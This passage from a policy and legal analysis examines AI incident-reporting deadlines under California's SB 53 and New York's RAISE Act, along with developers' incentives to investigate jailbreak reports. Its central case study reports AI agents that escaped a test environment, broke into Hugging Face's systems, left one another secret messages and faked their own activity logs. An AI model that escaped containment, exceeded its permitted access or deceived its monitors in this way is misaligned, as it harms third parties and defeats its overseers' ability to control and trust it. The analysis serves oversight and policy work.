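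Some delays are hard to avoid. A bypass that rarely works takes many attempts to confirm, chemists may disagree about whether an answer was useful, and a hospital may not know for weeks which injuries are permanent. If a warning includes no prompt, date or account name, an analyst has to search by subject alone, which could take longer than 15 days and still find nothing. A developer should ask the sender for more detail on the day the warning arrives, because a single date or phrase could shorten the search to an afternoon.

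## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the threshold

Matching a warning to an attack requires evidence of both the harm and what the model did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had evidence of the harm and OpenAI had evidence of what the model did, and the two companies took several days to realise that they were investigating the same event.

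Nobody had sent OpenAI a jailbreak report, and the agents got past OpenAI's controls by themselves. But the case raises both questions that decide a reporting deadline: whether the attack was reportable and when OpenAI discovered it. California officials have publicly answered the first, and many of the dates relevant to the second are public.

### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on internal research models in an environment it regarded as secure. The environment relied on Artifactory, a program that stores and fetches software packages. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised it, which led to an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in the program to get out of the environment.

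Dubach relays Hugging Face's timeline of what followed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The first action Hugging Face could recover was at 02:28 UTC on July 9. The agents entered its production systems, which run its live service, on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13. Its records contain 17,613 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

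Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, although accounts differ slightly on the day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials.

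The notice attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name its owner, because Hugging Face didn't know whose it was. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police and the public therefore heard about the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

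In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison describes what OpenAI did in the days after the notice. The table combines his dates with those above.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Finds an intruder and shuts it out | Has not connected its agents with an attack on Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Publishes its notice | Contacts Hugging Face, apparently to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI |
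| July 19 | Still doesn't know whose agents they were | Identifies the attack on Artifactory, links it to the cybersecurity tests and starts revoking credentials |
| July 20 | Says it has already revoked the stolen credentials | Asks for help revoking them, and realises that the two incidents are one |
| July 21 | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were behind the breach |

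OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI. In California, the state's view was that it had nothing to report.

### Why the state said that no report was due

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which parts of the law's definition the hack failed to meet.

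Most of the reasoning can be inferred. The agents escaped containment, but nobody is known to have died or suffered a bodily injury, so the attack was not a reportable loss of control. For the same reason, the category for model weights would not have applied even if the agents had reached any weights.

The catastrophic-risk category is less simple. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and Hugging Face suffered some harm. If any harm were enough once such a risk had materialized, the state would at least have had to consider whether the attack could foreseeably have caused more than $1 billion in damage. Cal OES may have concluded that it could not. Or it may read the category as requiring harm on a catastrophic scale, in which case a developer could cite the decision to argue that an attack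 that killed 12 people with a jailbroken model's help falls outside the category. The brief public statements fit both explanations.

Deceiving the developer is the category that best supports a report, because it requires no injury. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log looks very much like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

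The statutory exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were taking a test, and Mission Local similarly describes SB 53's reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation. A better argument for OpenAI is that agents trying to steal the answers to a test may not demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The state could answer that agents which hide their communications and attack a real company have shown that they can evade control, which is also part of the definition of catastrophic risk. Whether the agents' behaviour met the threshold seems a closer question than the state's short answer suggests.

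Cal OES may not have had all the relevant evidence at the hearing. OpenAI had first disclosed the message board in a conference presentation on August 5, according to Fortune (2026), but METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, did not publish their 91-page analysis until August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke. The office had still not publicly changed its position when the spokesperson's statement appeared in September.

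Snow's testimony is evidence of how Cal OES, which receives the reports, reads the law, but it doesn't bind a court or the Attorney General, who enforces the reporting duty. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention a claim for failing to report under SB 53. That is consistent with Cal OES's view, though Bonta may have preferred claims that don't depend on a disputed definition. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

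The decision is discouraging for someone with a jailbreak to report. If a successful attack on another company by hundreds of agents acting without permission falls below the threshold, a prompt that a researcher has tried only on her own account is very unlikely to reach it.

### When OpenAI would have discovered the attack

The dates would matter more if the facts had been slightly worse. If the break-in had disabled a service that a hospital relied on and injured a patient, and Hugging Face had mentioned the injury in its notice, there would have been a strong case that the attack was a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

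On July 16, OpenAI could have read about the injury but did not know that its agents had caused it. On July 19, it knew that its agents had attacked its own systems but had not connected the agents with Hugging Face. On July 20, it knew about the injury and that its agents had caused it. If discovery means knowing the facts, OpenAI's report to Cal OES would have been due on August 4, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 23 if that law had been in force.

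If constructive knowledge were enough, an enforcer would point to the strange communications in May and the outage in early July. Those signs came before the attack, so they could not have started the 15 days. But they might show that a careful developer would have been watching closely enough to see its agents enter Hugging Face's systems on July 11, which would have made a report due on July 26. The choice of reading would therefore have moved the deadline by nine days, even though the developer worked out what had happened fairly quickly once it began to look.

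Proving what OpenAI should have known would be hard with the evidence now public. OpenAI limited the period that METR and Redwood could examine. Fortune gives it as July 7 to 13 and Mission Local as June 26 to July 13, and neither period includes May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the policy organisation Encode AI told Mission Local that it was an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it", which a court would need to determine in a dispute about discovery.

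Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The court can rule on those claims without deciding what "discovering" means, but the documents could show how long a company can have a warning before anyone there understands it.

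OpenAI's agents were also behind an earlier case with a much longer delay. One of them entered an Australian Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August and notified the government on September 10, twelve weeks after the event. This was not a jailbreak report either, and access to a portal is not in itself a critical safety incident. If it had been one, OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the incident on or after August 26. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline even if it had discovered the incident on the last day of August. A 15-day deadline that ran from the event itself would have expired in early July, before OpenAI knew about it.

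In some cases the first public account comes from someone other than the developer. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The victim of an attack can usually describe the damage but may not know which company's model was involved, while the developer may not know that its model caused any damage. If the victim sends several developers the times of the attack, the network addresses and the account names, each can search its logs for them. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Both would make it easier to match an outside report with a developer's logs.

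### A jailbreak claim that led to export controls

The closest public example of a bypass claim leading to official action is the June suspension of Claude Fable 5, when the federal government imposed export controls over a potential narrow jailbreak. Here the government was the outside party making the claim. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and the public account mentions no victim. Under the definition of a critical safety incident, Anthropic would therefore have had nothing to report to Cal OES, even though the claim led the federal government to restrict two of the company's most important products.

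The case also shows that starting the deadline on receipt would work badly. If the 15 days had started when the government acted on June 12, a report would have been due on June 27, three days before it lifted the controls. The company would have had to report the event to California as a critical safety incident while telling Washington that it was a minor flaw.

A bypass claim can evidently have large consequences without starting either state's reporting period. It is harder to check whether any claim has started one, because a developer could have filed a report under SB 53 in response to an outsider's claim without the public knowing.

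### What the public can learn from confidential reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a researcher might never learn that their warning led a developer to report an incident.

There are good reasons for some secrecy, since a report might describe a weakness that the developer has not fixed or include details that would help an attacker repeat the incident. The argument is weaker for basic facts, such as how many reports Cal OES has received and how long after discovery they arrived. A developer could also publish its own account, as OpenAI did in July, because the exemption only limits what the public can demand from the state.

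The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027. This will be the only regular disclosure. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers will know that the office reviewed none, which would be informative given the incidents of 2026. If it contains one or two, readers may not be able to tell whether a developer or an outsider reported them, or whether a jailbreak was involved.

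Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that no event has met the definition, that developers have misread it, or that a developer has ignored its duty to report.

Bonta's lawsuit gives some idea of how much the state learns in other ways. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he complained OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of others. Neither account defines "incident", so the figure can't be compared with the number of reports due under SB 53.

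### Proposals to widen reporting

On August 21, before most of the official proposals, OpenAI published its call to monitor models in training for break-ins at other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, rightly calls OpenAI's definition of a serious incident narrow. The definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out weapons help, fraud and nearly everything else that people use jailbreaks for. The wording that Engadget quotes calls for monitoring but does not specify a duty to report the results.

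The researcher's biological-weapon prompt would therefore not be reportable under OpenAI's proposal, even after engineers had reproduced it.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On the same day, GovAI published its policy brief recommending that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

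GovAI's proposal is the most promising way to get verified bypasses reported, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a near miss. They could require reports only when an attacker has tried to cause harm and failed, which would cover a half-made toxin in a garage but not a researcher's jailbreak prompt. Or they could include any reproducible failure of a safeguard against mass harm, which would cover both and produce many more reports.

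In the summary of the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer and colleagues ask California to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". They cite models gaining unauthorized access to external databases as an example of a risk that is no longer hypothetical. "Serious" could include a reliable bypass of biological safeguards, but the summary's examples are events in which a model did something harmful or unauthorized. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES, so its ideas about sorting incident information may have some influence there.

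The most important proposal came from Newsom's own administration, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report the Government Operations Agency prepared after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. The governor presented it on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded incident reporting among the report's recommendations, and L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the expansion would include loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack. Since that attack is not known to have injured anyone, the change would presumably remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category.

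Removing the injury requirement would make the meaning of "loss of control" far more important. At present, a developer that reproduces a harmless jailbreak doesn't need to decide whether it has lost control of its model, because the answer makes no difference unless someone was injured. Without that requirement, a broad reading, under which a developer loses control whenever a user defeats its safeguards, would make every working jailbreak reportable. The administration's example points to a narrower meaning, in which the model escapes or acts against instructions, but the Legislature would have to write that meaning into the definition to rule out the broad reading.

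| Proposal | What it would add | Would a verified but harmless jailbreak be reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Monitoring of models in training or evaluation for attacks on third parties | No |
| GovAI, September | Near misses, and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Possibly, depending on the definition of a near miss |
| Carnegie, November | Sufficient information on serious incidents | Unclear, though the examples point to no |
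| Newsom administration, November | Loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack | Probably not, unless the broad meaning of loss of control applies |

The administration's report would also cut California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, making it shorter than New York's. In the worked example, where the developer links the bypass to an attack on day 12, the California report would be due on day 14 and the New York report on day 15. The meaning of "discovering" would matter even more, because a developer that wrongly counted from its lawyers' conclusion could miss the 48-hour deadline after taking only a few days to consider the definition.

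Under the same plan, the state might also learn of a verified bypass without anyone deciding whether it was an incident. Licensed outside organisations would test models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and those findings could include a reliable way around a model's biological safeguards. An independent researcher who found the same bypass would have no such channel unless the testing organisations agreed to accept reports from the public.

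None of these recommendations is binding. CalMatters reports that legislators can propose bills starting December 7, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators who want to know about dangerous jailbreaks before anyone uses them would do better to list verified bypasses of weapons safeguards as a separate category, with a stated severity test, than to rely on a broader loss-of-control category to cover them.

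## Whether the reporting duty discourages developers from investigating

Widening the definition of a critical safety incident would not bring in reports of attacks that developers haven't noticed, because on the best reading of both laws, the deadline starts only when the developer knows the relevant facts. Suppose the engineers reproduce the researcher's biological-weapon prompt, block it and close the ticket. If nobody searches the logs, the company won't learn that someone used the prompt in an attack a month earlier, and the deadline for reporting that attack won't start.

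A developer may fail to investigate without any bad motive. Analysts have other work and may consider the job done once they block the prompt. But a lawyer might point out that if the company finds an attack, it must report it and may then have to defend itself in court. Law professors and economists have studied this disincentive for decades, mostly in research on dangerous products and crimes by employees.

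### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) models firms that don't know how much harm their products cause but can pay to find out. Buyers can't observe the harm or tell whether a silent firm has tested its product. If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because some of them have never tested anything. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish the result either way.

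Let π(*h*) be a firm's profit when buyers know that the harm is *h*, and let E(*h*) be the average harm. Under mandatory disclosure, the value of testing is E[π(*h*)] − π(E(*h*)), the average profit after a published result minus the profit of a firm that buyers know hasn't tested. Under voluntary disclosure, testing is valuable only when the result is good, because a firm with a bad result earns the same as any other firm that discloses nothing.

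Suppose harm is equally likely to be low or high. A firm earns $10 million if buyers know the harm is low, $2 million if they know it is high, $5 million if they know the firm hasn't tested, and $4 million if the firm is silent and they can't tell why. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm earns $6 million on average if it tests and $5 million if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $1 million for the test. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can stay silent if it finds high harm, so it earns $7 million on average, against $4 million if it doesn't test, and would pay up to $3 million. A firm whose test costs $2 million will therefore test only if it can withhold a bad result.

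Mandatory disclosure can still be worthwhile even if it discourages investigation, because bad news is of little use to buyers if firms hide it. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In its model, sellers who can choose what to disclose spend too much on gathering information, so mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, and only buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. An AI developer resembles a seller. Both papers find that a duty to disclose reduces investigation, but they differ on whether the lost investigation would have been worth its cost.

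*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome when the seller already has private information before investigating. A developer that has just received the researcher's prompt is in a similar position, because it has reason to suspect misuse and Cal OES does not.

These models only partly apply to SB 53. The firms in them lose sales when they publish bad news, whereas a developer's incident report is confidential. The state also wants the report so that it can respond to danger, not so that customers can compare products, so the models' conclusions about social welfare don't carry over. The incentive problem still applies, because a developer gets no credit from the state for searching its logs and finding nothing, but must report an attack if it finds one.

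Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has the information, for example by issuing a subpoena. A subpoena could expose a developer that found an attack and hid it. If the developer never searched its logs, a subpoena would turn up the logs but no evidence that anyone there knew what they contained.

### Penalties that punish a company for looking

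*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines companies' liability for crimes and other deliberate wrongs by their employees. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever an employee breaks the law, however hard it tried to prevent this. Monitoring may deter some employees, but it also exposes more of the remaining wrongdoing, for which the company then pays. The title of an earlier paper, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994), refers to such effects.

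The alternative is duty-based liability, under which a company pays only if it failed to carry out a specific duty, such as monitoring its staff, investigating a suspicion or reporting what it found. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that this is generally better at getting companies to investigate and report. Strict liability is better at making companies bear the full cost of their activities and avoids the difficulty of specifying the duty. They therefore favoured combining high penalties for wrongdoing with large reductions for companies that carry out their compliance duties.

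SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but doesn't explicitly require them to investigate. It doesn't fine a developer for the incident itself, so one that finds an attack and reports it on time owes no penalty under the reporting section. Developers should therefore be less discouraged from investigating than a company that faces a criminal fine for whatever its auditors uncover. But a report may lead to claims under other laws, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on such laws.

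### When a search is worth its cost

A simple model shows when a developer would choose to search its logs after an outside report. It has six quantities:

- *c* is the cost of the search
- *p* is the probability that it finds a reportable incident
- *R* is the cost of reporting one, including lawyers, official questions and any lawsuits that follow
- *H* is the loss that the developer avoids by finding the incident early, for example by closing the attacker's account before a second attack
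- *q* is the probability that the incident comes to light later if the developer doesn't look
- *F* is the fine for not having reported it

The developer's expected cost is *p*(*H* + *qF*) if it doesn't investigate and *c* + *pR* if it does, so investigating lowers its expected cost when *p*(*H* + *qF* − *R*) is greater than *c*.

If "discovering" means actual knowledge, a developer that never investigated had no deadline, so the state can't fine it for missing one. The term *qF* drops out, and investigating is worthwhile only when *p*(*H* − *R*) is greater than *c*. If constructive knowledge is enough, *qF* stays, as long as a reasonable search would have found the incident.

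Suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $1 million, *R* is $1.2 million and *q* is 50%. Suppose also that a narrow search for the exact prompt costs $1,000 and a broad search costs $50,000 (500 reviewer hours at $100 an hour). These figures are invented to show which quantities matter.

| Case | Cost of search | Value of looking under actual knowledge | Value of looking under constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
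| Narrow search, $1 million fine | $1,000 | −$2,000, so it doesn't look | $3,000, so it looks |
| Broad search, $1 million fine | $50,000 | −$2,000, so it doesn't look | $3,000, so it doesn't look |
| Broad search, $3 million fine | $50,000 | −$2,000, so it doesn't look | $13,000, so it doesn't look |
| Broad search, $13 million fine | $50,000 | −$2,000, so it doesn't look | $63,000, so it looks |
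| Narrow search, $1 million fine, but early discovery saves $2 million | $1,000 | $8,000, so it looks | $13,000, so it looks |

The $3 million fine is New York's maximum for a repeat violation, and the $13 million fine is what a developer could owe for reporting 13 days late under the pending RAISE Act 2.0 bill. New York's existing triggers also depend on what the developer determines or learns, so the constructive-knowledge column describes a rule that neither state has clearly adopted.

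Under an actual-knowledge standard, the size of the fine makes no difference to a developer that hasn't investigated. Its incentive to investigate depends on whether the benefit of finding an incident early outweighs the burden of reporting it. A second attack would badly damage its business, but its engineers can block the researcher's prompt without searching the logs. *H* therefore includes only what the search adds, such as discovering that the attacker is still active or has found a variation that still works.

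A stronger tip can make a developer less willing to investigate. Suppose the researcher adds that people in a chat group are using her prompt, which raises *p* from 1% to 50%. Under constructive knowledge, the value of looking rises from $3,000 to $150,000, enough to pay for the broad search. Under actual knowledge, it falls from −$2,000 to −$100,000, because the search is now much more likely to lead to a report that costs more than it saves. Skipping the search for this reason is the kind of deliberate avoidance that a court is most likely to treat as knowledge.

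The formula leaves out one reason to look. If the incident comes to light anyway, which happens with probability *q*, the developer will know about it and have to report it. Not looking therefore saves the cost of reporting only with probability 1 − *q*. Under an actual-knowledge standard, looking is then worthwhile when *p*(*H* − (1 − *q*)*R*) is greater than *c*. With the original figures, the narrow search is worth $4,000, and the developer would make it. It would not if the probability of later exposure were below 25%. The duty is therefore most likely to discourage investigation when nobody outside the company is likely to connect the attack with the model.

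### What earlier self-reporting programmes can tell us

American regulators have tried to solve the same problem by treating companies leniently if they investigate and come forward. Arlen and Kraakman describe several of these programmes. The 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for companies reduce the penalty for companies that have carried out certain compliance duties. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 1993 and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1995 announced that they would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took appropriate steps to deter, report and correct violations. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had some form of environmental audit privilege, which limits the use of a company's own environmental checks as evidence against it. Some states also gave companies immunity for violations that they found, disclosed and corrected themselves.

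The spread of these policies shows that officials took the problem seriously, but not that the policies worked. Arlen and Kraakman analysed the rules, without measuring what companies did, and judged both the state privileges and the sentencing guidelines flawed because neither gave companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

This effect is difficult to measure because a rise in voluntary reports could mean that companies are looking harder, that they have more violations, or that they now disclose what they would have found anyway. A study would need to compare similar companies with and without the protection, before and after it began, and count their investigations as well as their reports. The states' different privilege laws would allow part of that comparison.

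Even good evidence from pollution control might not apply to AI. An inspector can sample the water downstream of a factory, but outsiders normally can't search a developer's chat logs, so a developer that doesn't look may be less worried about being exposed later than a factory would be. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the annual summaries from Cal OES will cover only the incidents it reviewed, so they won't show when developers chose not to search.

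### Penalties in California and New York

Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and only New York allows more for later ones. Neither law sets a minimum. In the text the New York State Senate published, $1 million is the maximum for a first violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's fines as starting at that amount.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that even a company that has met all its compliance duties should face liability equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the state has a 50% chance of learning about an unreported attack, a $1 million penalty satisfies that formula only if the failure to report caused $500,000 of harm or less, and a missed chance to stop a second chemical attack would cause far more.

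The penalties apply only to large developers. For a smaller developer, *F* is zero however "discovering" is interpreted, so any financial reason to investigate must come from the other quantities.

A higher fine should encourage developers to report incidents they know about, but when the reporting duty requires actual knowledge, it does nothing to make them look for others. In some settings, higher penalties can even reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller disclosed less often when the damages or the probability of getting caught went up, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. This effect probably wouldn't arise under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because customers don't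 receive the penalties.

### Published frameworks and public statements

Large developers' duty to follow their own safety frameworks may be the best answer in the current laws. If a framework commits the company to search its logs after every credible report of a weapons jailbreak, skipping the search is a violation even if there was no incident to find. The expected fine therefore doesn't shrink with *p*. If the state has a 1% chance of learning that the developer skipped the search and would fine it $1 million, the expected fine is $10,000, which is more than enough to justify the narrow search even under an actual-knowledge standard. To justify the broad search, the state's chance would have to be a little over 5%.

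Such a commitment also addresses a problem Arlen and Kraakman identified. A company may sincerely promise to investigate, but once something has gone wrong, an investigation costs money and may hurt the company. Staff who expect this won't take the promise seriously. A penalty for breaking the promise makes it more believable.

The weakness is that developers write the frameworks, and California's wording lets them be vague. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incidents, so the DFS office has a better basis for asking what staff do with an outside report. A developer can also withdraw a commitment, but if the change is material, both states require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

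The ban on misleading statements helps a little. Suppose a journalist asks about the researcher's prompt and the developer replies that it has no evidence of anyone using it to cause harm. If the company decided not to search, the reply is literally true but implies that somebody checked, so it could be a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would be hard to claim if the company had deliberately avoided searching. But a developer can avoid the problem by declining to comment, since the ban doesn't require it to say anything.

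### Employees who know that nobody looked

When a developer decides not to investigate, some of its employees usually know. An abuse analyst, for example, may have asked to investigate and been refused. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection applies at all frontier developers, not only large ones.

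If an employee shows in court that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also award legal fees and, when deciding whether to grant an injunction, must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up.

The analyst would have difficulty saying what the company did wrong, because failing to search doesn't violate the reporting section under an actual-knowledge standard. She would have to rely on a broken commitment in the framework, a misleading statement or a specific and substantial danger. The danger may be easy to show if the chat group is still active, but may not be if the only concern is a possible attack last year.

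An anonymous complaint through a large developer's internal channel could be more useful. The company must share complaints and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it may withhold a complaint from any officer or director accused in it. A quarter is much longer than 15 days, but once a complaint reaches the board, the directors can't easily say later that nobody raised the matter.

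Employees also raise the probability of exposure. If ten people know about the refusal and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the probability that at least one does is about 40%. The chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, but a company should not assume that a decision known to ten people will stay secret. Cooley notes that the amended RAISE Act has no AI-specific employee protections, so an analyst in New York has to rely on more general laws for protection.

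SB 53's employee protections don't cover the outside researcher. The act bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it doesn't address secrecy terms in bounty programmes. She can still write to Cal OES or, if she hasn't signed secrecy terms, publish. A dated copy of her email would show when the developer was warned. In the model, a researcher willing to publish raises *q*, and probably *H* too, because customers will think worse of a company that ignored her.

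### How confidentiality affects the cost of reporting

Confidential treatment lowers *R* because competitors and journalists can't get an incident report through a public records request. But neither law stops an attorney general from using the report in a lawsuit. In New York, the DFS office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety when they pass reports on, while New York's office "may consider" them. A developer's lawyers would probably see a report to New York as slightly more dangerous than one to California.

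Confidentiality may be weaker for voluntary reports. Both exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents. If a developer voluntarily tells Cal OES about a working biological jailbreak that has hurt nobody, its letter is probably not a report of a critical safety incident. Another exemption in the public records law might protect the letter, but the developer couldn't be sure of that when writing it. This uncertainty gives developers a reason not to volunteer information about flaws that the state would presumably like to have.

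### Comparing the remedies

A court could restore the incentive to look by adopting the constructive-knowledge reading of "discovering". Lawmakers or agencies have three other main options.

| Remedy | What it changes in the model | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate credible claims | Adds a fine for not looking, whether or not there was an incident | Both legislatures; possibly the DFS office by regulation |
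| Protection for prompt reports | Lowers *R* | Both legislatures; each Attorney General for their own lawsuits |
| Separate channel for flaws | Lowers the cost of reporting a bypass, and removes the need to decide whether it is an incident | Both legislatures; possibly the DFS office by regulation |

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should also require them to disclose what they find, because the requirement could not then discourage testing. Regulators know too little about what firms could find out to regulate this perfectly, but they can still require particular tests. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider.

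A rule for AI developers could similarly require a search for the submitted prompt, and for close variations of it, within a few days of any credible report of a weapons jailbreak. The search would take little work and leave a record, which would make compliance easy to check. But some developers would do only what the rule required. A rule that required "reasonable" investigation would be harder to evade but also harder to enforce. A fixed minimum search combined with a general duty to follow up on its findings would probably work best.

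The rule would also have to define a credible claim, or developers would spend their time investigating screenshots and pranks. A sensible minimum seems to be any one of a working prompt, a named victim or a specific account. If the DFS office adopted such a rule, a developer might argue that a duty to investigate isn't a reporting requirement.

Protecting developers that report promptly would require more than waiving the penalty for late reporting, which they do not owe anyway. The costs of reporting come from other laws and from victims' claims, and legislators would be right to hesitate before taking away a victim's right to sue. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs and prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence of fault but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. In the model, cutting *R* from $1.2 million to $800,000 would make the narrow search worth $2,000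 under actual knowledge, so the developer would do the search without any threat of a fine.

The Antitrust Division and the EPA announced their leniency by policy statement, so California's Attorney General could presumably do the same for lawsuits brought by the state. Such a policy wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. Arlen and Kraakman also give a reason to keep some liability, because a company that pays nothing for the harm it reports has less reason to prevent it. They are more sceptical of paying companies to report, since a company could profit from wrongdoing and then collect a reward for disclosing it.

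A separate channel for flaws would let a developer report a verified bypass without conceding that an incident had occurred. The report would become due when engineers reproduced the bypass, which they usually have to do anyway to fix it, so developers would have little reason to avoid the trigger. But the channel wouldn't lead developers to search their logs unless the form required them to say whether they had looked for earlier use of the bypass, over what period, and what they found. If a developer admitted it hadn't looked, the state would know where to ask further questions, and falsely claiming to have looked could violate the ban on misleading statements.

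A required search and limited protection for the resulting report would work better together than separately. A developer that had to search but got no protection would still face the full consequences of reporting an attack it found, and might be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. If reports were protected but no search was required, a developer that expected no one to find out could still save money by not looking. Smaller frontier developers would also need to face some penalty for skipping the search, or the new duty would be as hard to enforce against them as the existing duty to report.
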